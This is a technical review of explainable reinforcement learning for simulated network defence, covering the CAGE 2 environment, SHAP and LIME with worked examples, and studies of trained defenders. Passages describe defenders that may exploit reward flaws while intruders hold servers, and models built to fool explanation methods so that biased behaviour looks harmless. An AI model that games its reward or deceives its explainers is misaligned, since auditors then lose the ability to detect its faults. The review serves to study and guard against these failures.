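# Explainable reinforcement learning for cyber defence: methods, evidence and limits

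## How a learned defender makes decisions, and who needs them explained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. Researchers have used it to build agents that play chess and Go, control robots and, in recent years, defend computer networks. A network defender receives signs of intrusion and responds without waiting for a person, for instance by wiping a machine and reinstalling it from a clean copy. A neural network usually makes these choices, using many thousands of numerical weights that people cannot interpret. Explainable reinforcement learning studies methods for showing people why an agent acted as it did. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers on the subject.

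In security work, an explanation should be judged by whether it helps a person catch a bad decision. People may like an explanation, or trust the defender more after reading it, and still miss a mistake. Almost all the evidence comes from simulated networks. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) know of no defender in production that learned its responses by reinforcement learning.

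### The CAGE 2 network

The CAGE challenges are public competitions in which entrants submit defenders for a simulated network. TTCP, a defence research partnership of five English-speaking countries, runs them on a simulator called CybORG. The second challenge, CAGE 2, took place from April to July 2022, according to TTCP's *cage challenge* page. Researchers still use it widely.

The network belongs to an imaginary factory. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes 13 hosts (machines) in three subnets. The user subnet has five ordinary machines. The enterprise subnet has three servers and the defender's own machine. The operational subnet has three hosts and the operational server, which keeps the factory running. Firewalls force an attacker to work through the enterprise subnet to reach the operational one.

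*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) is the organisers' account of the rules. Each episode lasts 30, 50 or 100 turns and begins with the attacker in control of one user machine, User0. The defender can never evict the attacker from that machine. To do damage, the attacker has to find hosts, scan their services, exploit a weakness, gain administrator access and finally disrupt the operational server. Entrants faced two scripted attackers. B-line knows the layout and takes the shortest route, while Meander explores each subnet and tries to take every machine in it before moving on. A third script does nothing, to check that the defender leaves a quiet network alone. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) notes that simulated ordinary users add false alarms.

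On every turn the defender receives an observation of 52 bits, four for each host. Two of the four record whether the host shows no activity, a scan or an exploit, and the other two record whether the attacker has no access, user access or administrator access (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*).

The defender then picks one of 145 actions. Two of them, Sleep and Monitor, need no target. The other 143 are eleven types of action, each aimed at one of the 13 hosts:

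- Analyse inspects one host closely.
- Remove ends the attacker's session on a host, but fails if the attacker already has administrator access.
- Restore returns a host to a clean state whatever access the attacker has. It also interrupts the host's service for a time.
- Eight kinds of decoy imitate a vulnerable service. Setting one up takes a single turn, and the attacker usually wastes at least two on it.

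Kiely and colleagues give the reward for one turn as

R = −0.1 (H − 1) − S − B − 10 D

Here H is the number of ordinary hosts, and S the number of servers, that the attacker controls as administrator. B is 1 if the defender used Restore, and D is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. Subtracting one from H avoids penalising the defender for the attacker's control of User0. The best possible score is zero.

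Suppose the attacker administers User0, one other user machine and one enterprise server. Under this formula, the defender loses 1.1 points each turn. Restoring the server or the other user machine takes away one more point. A restored server saves one point on every later turn that it stays clean, but a restored user machine saves only a tenth of a point per turn, so it takes ten turns to recover the lost point, leaving aside where the attacker might go next. A defender that leaves an infected user machine alone near the end of an episode may therefore be maximising its reward.

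### From rewards to a policy

A policy is the rule that turns an observation o into an action a:

a = π(o)

Many policies give each action a probability and draw one at random, so the same 52-bit input can lead to a Restore on one occasion and a decoy on another. Rice and colleagues studied KEEP, a published defender for the later CAGE 4 challenge, and traced 88.9% of the variation in its results between episodes to the policy's own random draws and their consequences. An explanation of a single action by such a policy should include the probabilities of the other actions.

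Training looks for a policy with a high return, the total reward over an episode:

J = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Le and Stadler (2025) set γ to 1 when they define the best possible defender in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, so a point lost on the last turn counts as much as a point lost on the first.

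The value function is the return that a policy can expect from a given state s of the network:

V(s) = E[J | start in s, follow π]

The Q-value is the same expectation when the agent first takes a particular action and only then follows the policy:

Q(s, a) = E[J | start in s, take a, then follow π]

The choice on a turn hardly matters when the 145 Q-values are close together. A person with little time should look first at turns where they are far apart, because a wrong choice there would greatly reduce the expected reward.

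These definitions assume a known state, which a defender never has. Partial observability means that the agent receives incomplete information and can at best hold a belief, a probability for each possible state given the history h of its observations and actions:

b(s) = P(s | h)

Le and Stadler put the number of possible states in CAGE 2 at around 10³⁹. A 52-bit observation has fewer than 10¹⁶ possible values, so a single observation can fit an enormous number of states. Accounts differ on how much the simulator hides about the attacker's moves. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024), in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, write that the defender sees everything the attacker does by default, and object that real sensors are far less reliable. Le and Stadler's model includes exploits that raise no alarm, and Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, found software bugs that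 left some exploits out of the observation.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep Q-learning recur in this research. PPO adjusts the policy directly. It makes an action more likely when that action led to a better return than expected, and it limits how far each update can change the policy. Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate Q-values, correcting each estimate with the reward received and the best Q-value in the next state. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate.

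A buyer who sees only a defender's return learns little about how it behaves. Kiely and colleagues compared two of the strongest CAGE 2 entries over 100 turns and found that they behaved very differently. One mostly analysed hosts and removed the attacker early, and it lost about 14 points against B-line and 17 against Meander. The other relied on decoys and lost about 11 and 19.

### Why a defender is harder to explain than a malware classifier

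A malware classifier takes a file and returns a label. That label has no effect on the next file, and an analyst can often establish later whether it was right. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) excludes intrusion detection from its definition of the field because intrusion detection systems also identify threats without responding to them. The paper separates single-step decisions, which are based only on the immediate outcome, from sequential ones, in which an early action prepares for a later one.

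A defender's actions affect what it observes. In Le and Stadler's model, a host under the attacker's control can appear as "no detected activity" unless the defender has just analysed it, so a policy with memory may choose Restore because of an alert from several turns earlier. A policy without memory uses only the current 52 bits, but those bits depend partly on which host the defender inspected. Listing the bits that mattered is therefore only a partial explanation, because it doesn't show why the defender inspected that host.

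Rewards also arrive late. A decoy earns nothing on the turn when the defender places it. If it helps, it does so by preventing a ten-point loss, perhaps thirty turns later, and a log does not show losses that were prevented. A developer can estimate the benefit by rerunning the simulator without the decoy, but an operator on a live network cannot.

Oesch and colleagues point out that adversaries constantly try to change the rules of the game, so an explanation of why a defence works can go out of date. CAGE 2 contains only a mild version of this problem, because its attackers follow fixed scripts. Even so, Kiely and colleagues found that the decoy-based entry used mainly one type of decoy against B-line, but a wide mixture of decoys and more Restores against Meander. The most successful class of entries combined several policies, each trained against one attacker, with a selector that predicted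 which attacker was present. An explanation of such a defender's action therefore has to cover the selector's prediction as well.

### Three readers with different questions

How useful an explanation is depends on who reads it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which has the same main title as Saulières's later survey, uses "relevancy" to mean an explanation's ability to give insight to a particular audience. In cyber defence, it helps to distinguish three audiences.

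Developers want to know what the policy has learned and what to change in training. They have the simulator, the true state of the network and plenty of time, so they can use a chart of input weights over thousands of turns. Foley and colleagues had developers largely in mind when they called explainability an aid for researchers building better models.

The operator on shift decides whether to allow an action. If the defender proposes restoring an enterprise server during the working day, the operator has perhaps a minute to decide, and can see only noisy alerts, not the true state of the network. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that people who are not experts in the method may not understand low-level technical explanations. Few operators understand neural networks, but they know computer networks well, so a note that the server raised an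 exploit alert two turns ago would probably help them more than a list of 52 weights.

The auditor asks whether a decision was right given what the defender knew, and can object before or after the decision takes effect. Auditors depend on records, which are often poor. Rice and colleagues found that the official evaluation script for CAGE 4 saves actions and observations but not the reward for each turn or the true state of the network. An auditor with only that file cannot tell whether a given Restore was used on an infected machine. In a small team, the same person may be both operator and auditor, asking the operator's question during the shift and the auditor's question after it.

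### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the defender restored a particular server on turn 40. Attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME explain a decision by scoring each input's contribution to it. A global explanation covers the whole policy, such as what the defender usually does after an alert in the enterprise subnet. Saulières adds a target between the two, a sequence of actions, which suits cyber defence because an intrusion unfolds over many turns. An operator mostly needs local explanations, while an auditor needs both kinds, because only a view of the whole policy can show whether one doubtful Restore was an isolated error or part of a pattern.

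Methods also differ in when they produce the explanation. A post-hoc method explains a trained agent without changing it, often by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour. Foley and colleagues favour this approach because it keeps the performance of deep reinforcement learning, but the simpler model may not match the original. Faithfulness, which the 2022 survey calls fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation agrees with what the policy computes. Even a decision tree that copies a defender on 95 turns out of 100 could be wrong on the unusual turns that an auditor most needs to understand.

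The alternative is a policy that people can read from the start, such as a decision tree, a list of rules, an equation or a short program. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable copy to an opaque one. A readable policy raises no question of faithfulness, because people read the same rules that determine the defender's actions. However, it may not defend as well as an opaque policy, and a tree with several hundred branches may no longer be readable.

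### What counts as a bad decision

A bad decision is an action that was wrong given the evidence the defender had at the time. The outcome alone does not show whether a decision was bad, because outcomes also depend on luck.

Rice and colleagues scored every Restore by KEEP in 100 CAGE 4 episodes against both standards, and the results differed widely. Judged by the true state of the network, 45.6% were correct, meaning that the attacker held a session on the host just before the Restore finished. Judged by the evidence, 71.6% were correct, meaning that an alert had named the host since its last cleaning. At least 26% of Restores therefore hit a clean host that an alert had named. The evidence figure may be somewhat too high, because the reconstruction also counted traces of the defender's own last action. Alerts are also weak evidence, since in related runs against the standard attacker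 only 28.5% of the observations that marked a host as suspect coincided with a real intrusion. An auditor who accepted any past alert as a justification would let most needless Restores through, so the auditor has to weigh the strength of the evidence against the disruption the action causes.

The clearest example is restoring a healthy server, which carries a one-point penalty in CAGE 2 and, in Le and Stadler's model, also deletes the decoys on that host. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) describes the defender's task as balancing service availability against limiting the damage from attacks. A needless Restore reduces availability without limiting that damage. The decision is bad if nothing suggested that the server was compromised, but sound if a sensor error had just caused a close inspection to report an intruder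 with administrator access.

The opposite error is to ignore a compromised host. Whether the defender made this error again depends on the evidence it had. It cannot respond to an exploit that never appeared in its observation, but if it analysed a server, found an intruder and then spent ten turns placing decoys elsewhere, it appears to have made a mistake. User machines are harder to judge because the reward can make doing nothing the choice with the best return.

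The third example, a defender exploiting a flaw in the reward, is harder to spot. Emerson and colleagues found that in the original CAGE 2 software only certain types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host, so a defender trained there could learn to tolerate the others. Bates and colleagues found that an intrusion can also be missed without a bug. If the attacker takes a host and the defender clears it within the same turn, neither the reward nor the next observation shows the intrusion.

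They then trained some defenders on the standard CAGE 2 reward and others on a simpler one, which gave a point for each turn that the attacker stayed confined to the user subnet with no hosts compromised. The attacker gained administrator access in the enterprise subnet an average of 21.8 times per episode under the standard reward and 1.3 times under the simpler one. However, disruption of the operational server, the worst event in the game, was rarer under the standard reward, at 0.03 times per episode against 0.28. The counts do not prove that any defender was exploiting the gap, but they show that a defender can follow the official reward while an intruder repeatedly takes over servers. Explaining such behaviour by its expected return would be accurate but would not help an auditor, because the return itself is wrong.

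## How SHAP and LIME explain a single decision, and what the theory guarantees

SHAP and LIME are among the most widely used attribution methods. Each gives every input a number, which is positive if the input raised the output being explained and negative if it lowered it. Researchers first built both methods for classifiers and similar models, and Saulières counts them among the methods that reinforcement learning has borrowed. Both change the inputs, run the model again and record how the output changes. Neither needs the neural network's weights, so a developer can apply them to any defender that accepts test inputs.

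SHAP has stronger theoretical guarantees than LIME. The scores it assigns to the inputs add up to a defined total, and no other way of dividing that total meets a short list of fairness conditions. The theory does not specify which total to divide or what to feed the policy in place of an input treated as missing, and either choice can reverse the ranking of the inputs.

### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the idea with a parliament of 100 seats. Two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a vote needs a simple majority. Any two parties can win a vote together and none can win one alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third despite the difference in seats.

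To explain a policy, the inputs take the place of the players and an output of the policy takes the place of the payoff. Let F be the set of all n inputs, C a subset of them, and v(C) the output when the policy knows only the inputs in C. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every subset C that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the output when i becomes known. The first is the probability that exactly the inputs in C come before i when the inputs arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that input i makes, taken over all possible orders.

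The formula satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values of all the inputs add up to v(F) − v(∅), the output with every input known minus the output with none known.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always change the output by the same amount have the same value.
- Nullity: an input that never changes the output has a value of zero.
- Linearity: if an output is a weighted sum of two other outputs, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

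Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies all four axioms. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on this result in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, approximate a model by a sum with one term for each input, and that Shapley values give the only such sum with three properties. The terms add up to the model's output, a missing input's term is zero, and an input's term does not fall when the model changes so that the input matters more.

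All these proofs take v as given. A CAGE 2 policy needs all 52 bits to produce any output, so the person running SHAP has to decide how to define v for a subset of them.

### A worked Restore decision

Suppose that a defender scores the action of restoring one server as

Q(Restore) = 4A + S + 2AS − P

A is 1 if the attacker has access to the server, S is 1 if a sensor has detected a scan, and P is 1 if the defender's previous action succeeded. The numbers are invented, but the form is realistic because the term 2AS makes access and a scan together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. When all three inputs are 1, the score is 6.

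The simplest way to treat an input as unknown is to replace it with a fixed background value. If all three background values are zero, they describe a quiet server after a failed action. The background score is then 0, and SHAP divides 6 points among the inputs.

P lowers the score by 1 whatever the other inputs are, so its Shapley value is −1. The amounts that A and S add depend on their order. If A comes first, it adds 4, and S then adds 3 (1 on its own and 2 from its combination with A). If S comes first, it adds 1, and A then adds 6. Averaging over the two orders gives 5 for A and 2 for S. The three values sum to 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, as the efficiency axiom requires.

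An operator could read this as "the defender favours restoring the server mainly because the attacker has access", which is a fair reading for this policy and this background. The values could also help the operator catch a mistake. If S had by far the largest value, the operator would know that the defender favoured a disruptive action mainly because of a scan, which is weak evidence of an intrusion.

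### Choosing the number to explain

SHAP can divide an action's score among the inputs. It can also divide any of the three quantities that Beechey and colleagues distinguish: behaviour (the probability of an action), outcome (the policy's expected return from the current state) and prediction (an estimate of that return).

Their examples show how much these values can differ. A self-driving car reaches a junction where the sign points right, but both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. The sign influences which way the car turns, but its outcome value is zero. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so the estimated return is zero in every state and every square has a prediction value of zero, even when the agent must block a line or lose. On that turn, the opponent's two marks that force the block have the highest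 outcome values.

The same confusion could easily arise in security. An attacker's administrator access to an important server should lower a defender's value estimate, and an attribution of that estimate would highlight the access whether the defender restored the server or ignored it. Beechey and colleagues found several earlier studies that applied SHAP to the value estimate, and they warn against reading such results as explanations of the agent's behaviour. They also object to applying SHAP to the chosen action when the actions are separate options. SHAP averages outputs, and in CAGE 2 averaging actions 20 and 40 would give action 30, which might be a decoy on an unrelated host.

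Even the right action score does not explain a choice between two actions. Suppose that the defender scores Remove, the milder response, as 5A. With all three inputs at 1, Restore scores 6 and Remove scores 5, so the defender restores the server. Here are the Shapley values with the all-zero background:

| | A (access) | S (scan) | P (previous success) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |
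| Remove | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Restore minus Remove | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Access is the main reason Restore scores highly, but it raises Remove's score by the same amount. Restore scores higher than Remove because of the scan. An operator who saw only the first row would probably accept the action, while one who saw the last row might ask why a scan justified taking a server out of service when a milder action was available.

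The last row follows from linearity. If both scores are explained against the same background, subtracting one score's Shapley values from the other's gives the Shapley values of the difference between the scores, so no separate Shapley calculation is needed.

A PPO policy usually computes a raw score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities then equals the difference between their raw scores, so the same method applies. The probability of Restore alone is harder to interpret because it can fall when the score of any of the other 144 actions rises.

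### Kernel SHAP

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v(C) for every subset C of the inputs. Three inputs have 8 subsets, but the 52 bits of a CAGE 2 observation have about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values from a sample of subsets by fitting a weighted linear regression.

Each subset becomes a mask z, a list of ones for the known inputs and zeros for the others. The regression looks for the numbers φ that make

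g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

as close as possible to the policy's real output for each mask. The squared error for a mask with |z| ones gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ (n choose |z|) × |z| × (n − |z|) ]

The formula gives infinite weight to the mask with no inputs and the mask with all of them, which forces g to match the policy exactly at those two points.

The worked example shows why the method gives the right answer. Without P, the score is 7 when both remaining inputs are known and 0 when neither is, so their two values must add up to 7. The other two masks have equal weights and outputs of 4 (access alone) and 1 (scan alone), which add up to only 5. The best fit splits the missing 2 points equally, which gives 5 for access and 2 for scan, as before.

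Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression gives the exact Shapley values when it includes every mask. With 52 inputs there are 2^52 masks, which is too many to include. Masks with very few or very many known inputs get the most weight. All the masks with one known input have a combined weight of 1, compared with about 0.08 for all the masks with 26. A sample can therefore cover the masks with the most weight first, but the result is still an estimate with sampling error.

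Grouping the inputs can avoid the approximation. If the four bits for each CAGE 2 host count as one input, there are 13 inputs and 8,192 subsets, few enough for an exact calculation with a fixed background. The result shows which host mattered but not which alert on that host. This may suit an operator, who thinks in terms of hosts.

### LIME

LIME fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the policy's behaviour close to one decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, compare this to drawing a straight line that follows a complicated boundary near one point and nowhere else. LIME switches off random selections of inputs, runs the model on each altered version, and gives more weight to versions that are closer to the original. It then chooses the surrogate g that minimises

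Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's output for the altered input z, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the surrogate g simple, for example by allowing it only ten inputs. The weight π(z) is usually exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original input, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows.

This example again uses the Restore score without P, f = 4A + S + 2AS, and halves the weight each time an input changes from 1 to 0.

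| A | S | Weight | True score | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 6.78 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 4 | 4.44 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.44 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | −0.89 |

The best-fitting surrogate is −0.89 + 5.33A + 2.33S, so LIME would report 5.33 for access and 2.33 for the scan. Both numbers are higher than the Shapley values. The surrogate's score for the decision it explains also differs from the true score by 0.22, because LIME does not require the two to match.

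The result also depends on σ. The slopes approach 5 and 2 as the weights for all four states become equal, and 6 and 3 as the weights fall more steeply. The latter values are the actual drops in the score when only one input changes. No theorem establishes which setting is correct, and Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb. The ranking of the inputs stays the same in this example, but stronger interactions could change it.

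LIME needs little adaptation to explain a policy. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) treated an agent's choice of action as a classification task, with one class for each action. They used LIME on agents that play Pac-Man and agents that drive on simulated motorways, partly because it was reasonably fast. LIME produced separate weights for each available action, and they used these weights to extract rules such as "do not go north if there is a wall to the north".

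Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a linear surrogate may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the decision. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the model on the altered inputs and reporting the result to the user. An operator who receives LIME weights without that measurement cannot tell whether the fit is poor.

### The background changes the question

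If the server faces the internet and sensors detect scans on it all day, a sensible background has S = 1. The background score is then 1, so the full Restore score, with A, S and P all at 1, leaves 5 points to divide. The Shapley values become 6 for access, 0 for the scan and −1 for the previous action.

The policy and the decision are the same as before. With the all-zero background, the values explain why the defender scores Restore higher than it would on a quiet server, while with the new background they explain why it scores Restore higher than it would on the same server on an ordinary day. An auditor who sees "scan: 0" might wrongly conclude that the defender ignores scans.

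Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give an even simpler case. For the product of two inputs that both equal 1, a background of (0, 0) gives each input half the credit, while a background of (1, 0) gives it all to the second. They argue that every attribution method depends on such assumptions and that researchers should report the background with the results. Many applications use a sample of past inputs instead of a single point. A sample is more typical, but someone still has to choose it, and the attributions will change if it comes from a week with an unusual number of attacks.

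### States that never occur

A fixed background creates a more serious problem when the inputs depend on each other. Suppose that in the simulator the attacker always scans a server before gaining access, so the state with A = 1 and S = 0 never occurs. Now change the defender by lowering its Restore score by 4 in exactly those states:

Q(Restore) = 4A + S + 2AS − P − 4A(1 − S) = S + 6AS − P

Every state that occurs on the network has the same score as before, so the defender takes the same actions and earns the same return. With the all-zero background, however, the Shapley value of access falls from 5 to 3 and that of the scan rises from 2 to 4, which makes the scan the most important input. The third input stays at −1.

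The calculation changes because one of its orders adds access before the scan, so it needs a score for a state that never occurs. A neural network will output a score for that state, but nothing in training makes that score sensible. Two training runs could therefore produce defenders that behave identically but have different explanations. Beechey and colleagues consider changes in a policy's output uninterpretable when the calculation evaluates the policy on an invalid state.

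Every host in a CAGE 2 observation has this kind of dependence. Two bits encode three possible states of a host's activity, so switching the bits separately can produce a fourth pattern that never occurred in training. Treating the two bits as one input prevents this, but hosts still depend on each other because the attacker must go through the enterprise subnet.

A state that is unreachable in the simulator may be reachable on a real network. For example, an intruder with a stolen password can gain access without a scan. The original defender gives Restore a score of 4 for such an intruder if its previous action failed, and the altered defender gives it 0. That score of 0 is a dangerous weakness, and the lower value for access only weakly indicates it. A developer would find it much more reliably by testing the defender on that state directly.

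### Conditional Shapley values and their cost

Beechey and colleagues avoid impossible states by averaging over states that the policy really visits. If the policy knows only the inputs in C, they define the probability of an action as its average over all visited states that match those inputs:

v(C) = E[ π(a | s′) | s′ matches s on C ]

The average gives more weight to states that the policy visits more often. The same construction works for an action's score.

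This example again leaves out P and assumes that the network spends a third of its time in each of three states: quiet, scan only, and scan with access. The original Restore scores are 0, 1 and 7. With no inputs known, the expected score is 8/3. Knowing that the attacker has access raises it to 7, because access occurs only with a scan. Knowing only that there was a scan raises it to 4, the average of 1 and 7. The conditional Shapley values are therefore 3.67 for access and 0.67 for the scan. They are the same for the altered defender, because the calculation never uses the impossible state, access without a scan.

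A drawback of the method is that it can give a nonzero value to an input the defender ignores. For a defender that scores Restore as 7A and ignores scans, the scan still gets a conditional value of 0.58 in the same three states, because a scan makes access more likely. An operator might wrongly conclude that a faulty scan sensor would affect this defender. Some researchers therefore prefer to replace unknown inputs independently of the known ones, which always gives an unused input a value of zero. Beechey and colleagues reply that neural networks tend to use every available input to some degree, so unused inputs are rare.

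Which version to use depends on the purpose. Conditional values suit an auditor who asks what information was associated with a decision on the defended network as it was at the time. A developer who wants to know what the agent's neural network computes when a sensor fails needs the independent version or a direct test.

Conditional values are also hard to compute exactly, because this requires an average over every state for every subset of inputs. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, call this infeasible for large problems. Their method, FastSVERL, trains one neural network to estimate v(C) and another to predict the Shapley values from it. Once trained, the second network explains a decision in a single pass.

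They checked its accuracy on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 inputs and 53 states, which is small enough to compute exact answers. The average squared errors fell below 0.01, but errors in the first network made the second less accurate. On the largest version, with 36 inputs and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states, training took about 1.2 million updates for the first network and 0.7 million for the second. Nobody could compute the true values at that size, so the results show that training converged, but not that the explanations were correct. CAGE 2 is larger still, with 52 input bits and far more states.

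A variant without the first network roughly halved the training time on the small game and removed the error that the first network passes on. Retraining the defender makes the explainer out of date in either case. When Beechey and Şimşek trained the policy and the explainer together, the explanation error rose sharply as the policy improved, unless the explainer received at least ten updates per policy update.

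### Unstable samples and disagreeing methods

The small examples above used every possible state, but with 52 bits, LIME and Kernel SHAP have to sample. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes LIME as unstable by design, because each run draws a new set of altered inputs and can give different weights for the same decision. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this noise, since distant samples have little influence. The amount of noise depends on the model and the number of samples, so a developer can measure it for a particular defender by running the explanation twenty times and reporting the spread of the weights.

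Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but not more accurate. *Extending XReason* (2025) tested SHAP and LIME on a classifier for network intrusions. SHAP gave identical values when the researchers ran it twice, but its ranking of the inputs had an average correlation of only 0.14 with a formal method that finds the smallest sets of inputs sufficient for a prediction. For LIME, the average correlation was 0.18. The paper treats the formal method as correct, but a smallest sufficient set and an average contribution are different things, so low agreement does not prove that SHAP or LIME was wrong.

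Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that a disagreement between methods reveals something about the model only if both use the same background and alter inputs in the same way. A security team that runs SHAP and LIME with default settings learns little about its defender from whether the two agree.

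### One step at a time

An attribution covers a single step. In the worked example, P carries one bit of history, and its value of −1 shows that an earlier success made Restore less attractive, but not what the earlier action was. If a defender has memory, an attribution over the current observation also leaves out everything stored from previous turns.

Outcome values measure how much each input is worth over the rest of the episode, but they do not show on which later turn the benefit arrives. Beechey and colleagues define them by letting the agent act on partial information whenever it is in the state under study and follow its normal policy everywhere else. Estimating them requires many simulated continuations. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) distinguishes methods that find important inputs from methods that find important steps, and notes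 that the first kind often explains low-level details rather than higher-level decisions.

Single-step explanations do not easily add up to an account of the whole policy. Beechey and colleagues proved that any input's conditional Shapley values for an action's probability average exactly zero over the states the policy visits, because each value measures a departure from the average over those same states. An auditor who averaged a month of these values would therefore find that no input appeared to matter. Averaging their absolute sizes avoids the cancellation but loses the direction of each effect.

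### Models built to mislead

The altered defender's explanation above changed by accident. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that someone can change an explanation on purpose. They built classifiers that made biased decisions on real data but responded differently to the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. On data about criminal risk, crime rates and credit, the original classifiers decided purely by race or gender. The modified versions were still biased on real cases, but their explanations made them look harmless.

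These were classifiers, not defenders, and the attack requires control over the model. But the weakness applies to any explanation that depends on outputs for unrealistic inputs. A company that buys a defender from an outside supplier should not accept SHAP or LIME charts as proof that the defender has no hidden behaviour. Conditional values prevent this attack if the calculation uses only realistic states, but the company then has to collect those states itself and estimate the averages correctly.

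### Testing an attribution

Researchers test faithfulness indirectly because they have no true attributions to compare an explanation with. The most common test removes the inputs with the highest attributions and checks whether the output changes more than it does when other inputs are removed. Cheng and colleagues describe a version for reinforcement learning that measures the agent's performance over whole episodes. Performance over an episode is closer to what a security team cares about, but it mixes the effect on one decision with everything that follows from it.

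A more exact test, called infidelity, measures the average squared error in the changes an explanation predicts. For each removal, the tester adds up the values the explanation gave the removed inputs, subtracts the actual fall in the output and squares the result. In the example without P, removing access lowers the true score by 6, removing the scan lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 7. The Shapley values predict falls of 5, 2 and 7, for an infidelity of 0.67. LIME's slopes predict 5.33, 2.33 and 7.67, for an infidelity of 0.44.

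LIME's values have the lowest error that any pair of numbers could have on this test. If the tester only removed both inputs together, the Shapley values would do better than LIME's, with no error. The choice of removals decides which method scores better, much as the choice of background decides the values. Removal can also create impossible states, where a large change in the output may only show that the policy reacts strangely to such states. This kind of test doesn't protect against the models that Slack and colleagues built, because it relies on the same artificial inputs.

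Sarpong and Commey describe a remedy that removes the supposedly important inputs from the training data and trains a new model. If the attribution was right, the new model should do much worse than one trained without randomly chosen inputs. For a defender, this requires several full training runs for each set of removed inputs, because results vary between runs. The test also measures the retrained policy instead of the original. A new defender trained without the scan bits might learn to rely on exploit alerts, so its good performance would not show that the original ignored scans.

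An auditor can do a check that takes less work by searching the log for two real observations that differ in a single input and comparing the scores the defender gave them. Because neither observation is artificial, a misleading model has no unusual input to react to. But suitable pairs may not exist. In the worked example, the log contains no case of access without a scan, so the recorded data cannot show how much the scan mattered once the attacker was inside.

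## Attribution and ablation studies of trained defenders

Few researchers have applied these methods to agents that defend networks, and *DeepXplain* (2026) still describes the use of explainable reinforcement learning in cyber defence as limited. In one of the most detailed studies, Foley and colleagues built a defender for CAGE 2 and examined it with SHAP and ablation (removing an input and measuring what changes). They found that the defender depends heavily on knowing which machines the attacker has reached. They also asked whether it was defending the network or only exploiting the reward, but their evidence on this is much weaker.

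### One specialist for each attacker

Like the most successful CAGE 2 entries, the defender has a controller that predicts which attacker is present and hands the turn to a sub-agent trained against it. All the sub-agents learned by PPO. The Meander specialist receives the standard 52 bits. For B-line, the authors trained two alternatives:

- AK ("action knowledge") receives the 52 bits and one more, which records whether its previous action succeeded.
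- SR ("state representation") receives 27 numbers. Each host has one number for activity and one for compromise, and the last number records whether the previous action succeeded.

Both B-line specialists also trained with curiosity, an extra reward for reaching situations the agent cannot yet predict well. B-line takes nearly the same path every time, so an agent trained against it may learn to handle little else.

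Over 1,000 episodes of 100 turns, the Meander specialist lost an average of 17.71 points against Meander. The B-line specialists, AK and SR, lost 14.43 and 12.95 points against B-line. They did far worse against Meander, where AK lost 145.26 points and SR lost 269.64.

### Graphs of the attackers

Before designing the controller, Foley and colleagues recorded each attacker's action on every turn, its outcome and the resulting change of state. They drew the records as graphs, with arrows for actions. The first four turns were enough to tell the attackers apart.

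The graphs led to a simple rule. If the attacker scans two different hosts in the first four turns, it is Meander. Otherwise it is B-line, or there is no attacker. A second controller, called a bandit, learns a separate set of scores for each four-turn sequence of observations. It gains a point for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess.

Both controllers identified the attacker in 100% of 1,000 test episodes. After four turns, an earlier PPO-trained controller from the same group correctly identified B-line in 76.8% of cases and Meander in none.

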